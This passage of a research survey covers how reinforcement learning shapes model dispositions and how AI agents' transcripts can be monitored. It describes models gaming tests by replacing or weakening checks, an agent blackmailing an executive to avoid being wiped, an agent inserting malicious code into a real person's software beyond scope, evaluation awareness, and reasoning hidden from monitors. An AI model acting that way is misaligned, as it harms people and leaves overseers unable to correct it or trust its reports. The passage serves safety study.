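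Training can also make new use of what the base model already represents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reviews several earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing circuits and adjusted existing abilities. Some activation patterns that correspond to a behaviour also stay the same between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Likewise, the features that GRPO made more active in the trait-hitchhiking experiment were all present before training.

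A disposition is harder to find by comparing models if training produced it by reusing existing features. Researchers use tools called crosscoders to look for features that only one of two models has. But if training made a model flatter users more by activating an old feature in more situations, there might be no new feature. Researchers would have to compare when the feature activates in each model, not just whether each model has it.

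### Traces in unrelated text

The experiments in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* are a strong argument against examining only the positions where two models' outputs diverge. They cover 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or keeping a word secret. The method needs no access to the training data:

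1. Run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences separately for each of the first five tokens.
3. Translate each average difference into the words it most resembles.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the result.

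One of the models, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, showed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The words associated with its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the difference added, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about a "cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent then used these results to try to work out what each model's training had been about. It identified the general purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well. The evidence came from the opening words of texts unrelated to the training, so a search restricted to divergent positions in relevant responses could easily have missed it.

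The trace did have some effect on the models' output, however. Removing it made the models worse at predicting their training data and better at predicting unrelated text.

Reinforcement learning may not leave traces this clear. Each fine-tuned model was trained on examples about a single subject, and the researchers suspect that overfitting caused the traces. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them, though some models then learned the intended material less well. Reinforcement learning only on competition mathematics is also narrow, so it would be a good case to test. A frontier model trained on thousands of different tasks is less likely to have one constant trace that describes them all.

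### Giving cheating a place of its own

Developers can also try to decide before training where in the model a disposition will end up. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced gradient routing, in which the trainer chooses which weights each example may update. GRAFT, the method mentioned earlier for dealing with detected cheating, applies this idea to the reinforcement learning of language models. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two groups of new neurons, called "retain" and "forget", to every layer of a frozen model. The model generates its rollouts with both groups active, and a monitor checks them for cheating. Flagged rollouts update only the forget group, at double strength, while all other rollouts update both groups. The team also trains the model with only the retain group active, usually on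 separate tasks that leave no room for cheating. At the end, they delete the forget group.

The monitor doesn't affect the reward in the main training, so a model gains no reward by hiding its cheating. This matters because a model penalised for the cheating a monitor flags can still cheat in ways the monitor misses. The team trained Qwen3-8B on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value. The model also had to return the test that checks its answer, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting a rule from the test, or changing the problem. The monitor detected only the replaced tests. When the team penalised what the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted a rule in about 26% of responses.

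With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of responses during training, but cheating of every kind fell almost to zero after the team deleted the forget group. On a version of the puzzles that doesn't allow cheating, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both groups learned from every rollout, deleting one still left a cheating rate of about 22%, so the routing was essential.

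The team also tried a supervised version on Qwen3-32B, using programming examples, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating examples were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained only on honest examples. The researchers note that ignoring such an instruction isn't always desirable. Without that prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

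GRAFT often taught the intended task less well than a penalty did, perhaps because some useful learning went into the neurons that the team later deleted. If the model starts cheating in every rollout, it has no honest ones left to learn from. In two of six toy environments, tested with a much smaller model, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero without the separate training of the retain group. The reinforcement learning experiments used simple monitors and single-response tasks, so we don't know how well GRAFT would work for agents monitored by another language model.

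It is also unclear how far GRAFT concentrates cheating in the forget group. In the puzzles, the model may never have learned the undetected kinds because the detected kind already earned the reward. Deleting the forget group would then remove the only cheating the model had learned. That explanation can't account for the supervised experiment, where the examples were fixed, but Ward and colleagues think their evidence that the forget group absorbs undetected cheating is weak. The forget group also has neurons in every layer that act on every token, so GRAFT confines a behaviour to certain weights but not to certain positions.

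### A procedure for one trait

Suppose that reinforcement learning has made a model agree more often with users' false claims, and we want to know what changed inside it. The studies above suggest this procedure:

1. Run the base and trained models over the same responses and mark the divergent positions. Replace the trained model's tokens there with the base model's, a few at a time, to see which ones affect how often the finished response agrees.
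2. Pair each important position with an unchanged one that has similar entropy and a similar place in the response, and the same word if possible.
3. At every layer, subtract the base model's activations from the trained model's. Do this at both sets of positions and in unrelated text.
4. Add the differences to the base model's activations, and subtract them from the trained model's. As a control, do the same with random changes of equal size.
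5. Generate complete responses and measure how often each altered model agrees with false claims, how often it agrees with true ones, and how well it does on ordinary tasks.

Meng and colleagues have done the first step for accuracy in mathematics. For agents, it may help to start with units larger than tokens. In *CO-GRAFT* (unrelated to GRAFT), Selvendran (2026) had two search agents, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, share control of a single attempt. For example, one model might write the reasoning and the final answer while the other decided when to search and wrote the queries. Selvendran tried all 16 ways of dividing these four roles and found that better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain.

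The second step has the least precedent in the experiments described here. Meng and colleagues' control used random positions, most of which probably had low entropy. Comparing these with divergent positions would mainly show how a model represents uncertainty. Matching the positions by entropy avoids this problem.

Researchers have carried out versions of the remaining steps, on different models and for different purposes. Researchers studying narrow fine-tuning compared activations in unrelated text, then added and removed the differences. Syed added fixed numbers to a model's activations and measured the effect on accuracy. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating, and probes (classifiers that read a model's activations) that detect it. The fourth step is necessary because a signal that accompanies cheating may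 not cause it.

The unrelated text in the third step guards against the mistake of subtracting the average difference at the unchanged positions from the average at the divergent ones and studying only the remainder. If training had added the same numbers at every token, as in Syed's edit, this subtraction would remove the cause. Both the remainder and the subtracted part therefore need testing. If the remainder makes the base model agree with false claims, the change is local. If the subtracted part does, training has changed the model everywhere, but the effect is visible in only a few places.

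If neither part has an effect, the divergence may originate earlier, perhaps while the model processes the user's message, and appear only several words into the reply. The early refusal signal that Ri and colleagues found suggests that this can happen. The fourth step should therefore also cover earlier positions, including those in the prompt, where there is no output to diverge.

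## Where in an agent's transcript are its decisions made?

The transcript of an AI agent that does something harmful may run to hundreds of steps. An investigator can usually find the harmful action quickly, but the agent may have become likely to take it many steps earlier. Monitoring an agent during the run is harder, because the monitor must choose which steps to examine before anyone knows how the run will end.

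### The agent loop

A transcript grows in a loop. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, break one round of it down roughly as follows:

1. The agent's software assembles a context from the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and the list of available tools.
2. The model writes tokens, often some reasoning followed by a request to use a tool.
3. The software turns the request into an action, such as a database query.
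4. The tool returns a result.
5. The software adds the new text and the result to the context, and the next round begins.

A single token can change which action an agent takes. Suppose a customer-support agent has written "I should" and gives "check" a probability of 60% and "refund" 40%. If the sampler draws "refund", the agent pays out the money. If it draws "check", the agent looks up the order and may find that the customer isn't entitled to a refund. The two runs then have different tool results in their contexts. Runs can also diverge when they sample the same tokens, because a live database may return different records for the same query.

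*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's first chosen action from the list of options and ran the agent again. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs. Some of this divergence is unavoidable, since an agent that lands on a different page has different links to choose from.

### Finding a decision by resampling

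Suppose an agent with access to a company's email blackmails an executive. An investigator cuts the transcript after each of five steps, generates 100 continuations from each cut, and counts how many end in blackmail. The figures are invented.

| Last thing the agent wrote or did | Continuations that end in blackmail (%) |
|---|---|
| "I'll read the inbox in order." | 5 |
| "Two of these emails are urgent." | 6 |
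| "The affair gives me leverage over him." | 55 |
| "There isn't much time left." | 60 |
| sent the threatening email | 100 |

With 100 continuations per cut, the difference between 55% and 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so it may be noise. The sentence about leverage is clearly a decision point. The last step brings the rate to 100% only because sending the email is the blackmail. Just before that step the rate was 60%, so the agent still turned back in two out of five continuations.

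We can also infer from these numbers that the sentence about leverage was unlikely. The 6% chance of blackmail before it is an average over everything the agent might have written next. If sentences like this one lead to blackmail 55% of the time, the agent can write them at most 0.06/0.55, or about 11%, of the time, because otherwise the average would be above 6%.

Researchers differ on which step to call the cause of an outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call only carries out the decision made in the step before. Resampling the harmless lookup also changes the outcome, because the agent then redoes every later step, including the decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step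 at which resampling still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment.

In the blackmail example, this rule would select the step where the agent sends the email, its last chance to turn back. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with the ideal one would prevent the failure. That would probably be the sentence about leverage. The latest point is more useful for blocking the harm, and the earliest for finding out what went wrong.

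Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the step that caused the failure takes much less computation than either method, but it is unreliable. Shah reports that the best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark for this task, is about 14%. Shah's method has so far passed tests only on small synthetic cases with a known answer.

### What resampling costs

Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence in a 60-sentence chain of reasoning produces 6,000 continuations, each running to the end of the response. If they are about as long as the text they replace, the model has to write roughly 3,050 times as much text as the original. An agent's continuations also contain tool calls, and repeating a real refund would pay the customer again, so the investigator needs a simulated environment or one that can return to an earlier state.

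Searching in two stages takes a quarter as many continuations. Sampling at every tenth sentence takes 600, and testing the nine remaining cuts within the stretch where the odds changed most takes another 900. This works if the odds change once and stay changed, but it would miss a rise and fall within the same ten sentences.

### Which sentences lead to blackmail?

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a blackmail scenario that Anthropic researchers devised. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a consulting firm. It learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson will wipe it at five o'clock that day, and that Johnson is having an affair.

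The team tested four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, two Qwen models and a Nemotron model. For each model, they took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A language model sorted the final responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown. The team also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

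They first measured a sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of outcomes with the sentence in place and with a different sentence written by the model there. By this measure, every kind of sentence mattered about equally. But when a sentence is replaced, the model often writes the same idea again a little later, which hides the sentence's effect. They therefore kept resampling until the idea did not reappear, and then measured the outcomes again.

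When the idea was absent from the rest of the reasoning, planning sentences stood out. A typical one proposed emailing Johnson and threatening to expose the affair. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision comes from recognising the leverage and forming a plan.

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect on the outcomes. Removing them changed the outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 nats, a shift of two to four percentage points for a two-way outcome near 50%. They were also the easiest sentences to remove, taking one to four attempts.

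So an investigator who took the transcript's stated motive at face value would probably have the wrong explanation. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the threat of being wiped influenced the model. The emails announcing it were in the prompt throughout, and a model could respond to them without writing about its survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't regard it as definitive.

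### Resampling and editing by hand

An investigator could also rewrite a sentence and let the model continue. To compare this with resampling, Macar and colleagues added sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. For the resampled version, they drew many next sentences from the model itself and kept those with the intended meaning.

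The imported sentences had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. About a quarter of the imported sentences made no difference even to the text immediately after them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. Models tended to ignore sentences that didn't fit or to reverse them soon afterwards.

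An edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the idea is unimportant. But the comparison may exaggerate the effect of doubt itself, because when a model expresses doubt in its own words, the same sentence may already point towards another plan.

The team also found a way to study kinds of sentences, instead of single transcripts, with less computation. Qwen3-8B read résumés and decided whether to interview the candidate. For each version of a résumé, the team generated 500 chains of reasoning, took only one continuation from each sentence, and averaged over groups of similar sentences. Calling a candidate overqualified made rejection more likely. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had a minuscule effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

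### Noticing a risk and acting on it

Resampling shows where the odds changed but not whether the agent understood the danger. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) score the agent's understanding of the danger separately from its actions. They started with 157 agent transcripts in which an ordinary request led to a risk. They cut each transcript where the risk first appears, and cut 54 of them again just before the risky action. The model under test then writes the next thought and action.

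In one case, a smart-home agent has to switch off devices. The early cut tests whether the model realises that some devices should stay on. The later cut comes after the agent has retrieved the list of devices, and tests whether it leaves the refrigerator and the security camera on.

A panel of language models judges whether the thought recognises the risk. It also judges whether the action is safe and classifies it as carrying out the request, asking for information, asking for confirmation, investigating further, proposing an alternative or refusing. The test has 1,249 items, including rewritten versions of the scenarios.

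Shang and colleagues ran it on 20 models. The frontier group included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have overtaken.

| Models | Unsafe actions when the request can be fulfilled safely (%) | Unsafe actions when it can't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4 | 26.8–40.0 |
| Other general open-weight models | 12.0–21.5 | 57.9–82.6 |

Agents that acted unsafely had most often overlooked the risk and then carried out the request. Recognising the risk helped but wasn't always enough. When Llama-3.1-8B spelled out the future harm in its thought, about half of its actions were still unsafe. A monitor that only checked whether the agent had recognised the risk would have passed those unsafe actions.

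Small changes in the situation also turned safe actions into unsafe ones. Removing the chance to review the action beforehand did this in 45 of 86 cases where a model had acted safely, and increasing the number of people or things affected did so in 14 of 78.

The cut points in AURA-Eval come from reading the transcripts, not from measuring changes in the odds, so they are not decision points in the sense used here. The test also covers only the next step, so it can't show whether an agent would have corrected itself later. The findings about recognition are less solid than those about actions, because human annotators agreed with one another 64% of the time on how far a thought recognised the risk, compared with 89% on whether an action was safe.

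### Cheap signals for a monitor

Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to analysis after the fact than to live monitoring. To choose which parts of a transcript to examine, a monitor needs a signal that takes less compute. The findings on reinforcement learning suggest token entropy and divergence from the model as it was before this training as candidates. The type of action is another.

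Measuring token entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces the probabilities. *CreditFilter* estimated that uncertain tokens carried most of the forking value in mathematics, but the evidence from agents described earlier was mixed.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses entropy to choose where to branch when training coding agents. In one case, an agent fixing a numerical bug was about equally likely to open the test file, the implementation or the documentation. The run that opened the test file succeeded, and an alternative run that opened the documentation failed. The paper notes that one such pair can't establish that this choice caused the difference.

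Entropy can also miss a decision when one of the options starts out unlikely. The agent in the invented example wrote sentences about leverage at most 11% of the time. If one token determined whether the agent wrote such a sentence or a single alternative, that token's entropy was at most 0.34 nats, about half the usual cutoff for a high-entropy token.

Measuring divergence takes one pass of the earlier model over existing text, but it requires the earlier weights, which outsiders usually don't have for closed models. Cross-sampling showed that divergent positions account for much of the gain in mathematics. But many of the differences at these positions are harmless, such as "Perhaps" changing to "Maybe", and a monitor would have to sort through even more of them if the model's language drifts during training.

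The type of action is visible in the transcript. In AURA-Eval, refusals were always safe, and proposed alternatives were generally safe. When a request couldn't be fulfilled safely, frontier models' unsafe actions were mostly executing it directly or gathering more information. A monitor could also sort actions by what they do and examine every payment or deletion.

| Signal | What the monitor needs | What the experiments tested | Main blind spot |
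|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | next-token probabilities | prediction of success or reward | an agent that is sure of a harmful action |
| Divergence from the earlier model | next-token probabilities from both models | effect on accuracy in mathematics | dispositions older than the reinforcement learning |
| Type of action | the transcript | rates of unsafe behaviour | the earlier choice that led to the action |

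Only the evidence on types of action concerns unsafe behaviour, but Shang and colleagues used the types to classify responses, not to direct a monitor. A direct comparison of the signals would use resampling to locate decision points in harmful transcripts, then count how many fall in the top 5% of positions ranked by each signal. Randomly chosen positions would serve as a control.

For now, the type of action seems the best guide to what a monitor should block, since the harm happens through actions. Entropy and divergence are more promising for choosing where to resample afterwards.

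### An agent that is never uncertain

An agent firmly disposed to misbehave may be as sure of its harmful action as of its spelling, and entropy would then show nothing unusual. Resampling has the same weakness. The expected forking values still add up to V(1 − V), where V is here the probability of harm. The total is only about 0.01 if the agent causes harm 99% of the time, and zero if it always does, in which case the transcript has no decision point to find.

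Something close to this happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model tried to insert malicious code into the software of a real person unconnected with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later resumed the run in simulation from just before the model submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of its earlier work, indicating that the person was real and had no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. But when asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope, even with only about four of these edits.

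One reply is to start earlier. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. These actions weren't all the same kind of attack, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the resumed runs, but it means that misbehaviour wasn't certain at the start. With V at 21%, the expected total forking value is 0.17, which must come from choices and tool results somewhere in the run.

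Investigators can also change the situation instead of resampling the same one. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, the model still attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. So the behaviour depended far more on instructions than on evidence of harm. Resampling from the unedited transcript would not have revealed this. The earlier comparison of edited and resampled sentences suggests some caution, because facts the model had discovered for itself might have carried more weight than facts in an edited summary.

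Divergence from the earlier model can identify a confident choice if reinforcement learning made the model confident. Suppose the earlier model gave a harmful option a probability of 5% and the trained model gives it 99.9%. The trained model's entropy is 0.008 nats, but the KL divergence is 2.98 nats, far higher than at most positions. But if the disposition came from pretraining or SFT, the two models may agree, and the divergence would not reveal the choice.

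The type of action is a useful signal no matter how confident the agent is. A monitor that checked every attempt to change someone else's software would have covered this attempt.

### A decision spread over many sentences

Some decisions aren't made at any single point in the transcript. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied longer and longer parts of it into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers each time.

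The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider. In the team's full set of responses, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, and warn that a monitor may find no single lie in it. *The Troy Moment* (2026) similarly notes that an agent's consequential behaviour can be hard to reduce to one misaligned decision.

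Resampling can still detect a gradual change if the investigator compares points that are far apart. Suppose the chance of harm rises from 10% to 90% over 40 sentences, by 2 points per sentence. For a 2-point rise to be twice its standard error, the investigator might need 5,000 continuations at each cut. The total change of 80 points would be obvious with 100 continuations at the beginning and 100 at the end. Small divergences from the earlier model also add up over a long transcript.

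When a few steps share responsibility for a failure, Shah divides it between them with Shapley values, a method from game theory. In a synthetic test, two steps each went wrong 30% of the time, and the run failed only if both did. Rerunning a failed case from the first mistake avoided failure 91% of the time, and rerunning from the second avoided it 70% of the time. Adding these gives 161%, which counts part of the effect twice. The Shapley method averages each step's effect over cases where the other mistake stays in place and cases where it doesn't. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps, close to an equal share of the true total of 0.91. The computation needed grows quickly with the number of steps.

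### How far can monitors rely on written reasoning?

Resampling measures how a piece of text affects the outcome, whether or not the text is honest. Monitors that read the text depend more on its honesty. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described written reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to detect an intention to misbehave, and one that might not last.

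The Mythos 5 investigation shows some of the difficulty. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the transcripts in which the model went through with the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. That reasoning was often poor. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the software's owner must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor could accept such a bad justification and let the action pass.

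In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

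One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. As models become able to work out more without writing, fewer of their decisions will leave text to read or resample.

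Models may also behave differently in tests. The same report says that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings of the model connected awareness of being evaluated to a concrete choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A decision point in a test transcript may therefore depend on the model's belief that it is in a test, and might not exist in ordinary use.

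Reinforcement learning contributes to part of the trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can each increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. The ability to solve problems without written reasoning improved with better base models and some architectural changes. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more capable. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires a long chain of reasoning.
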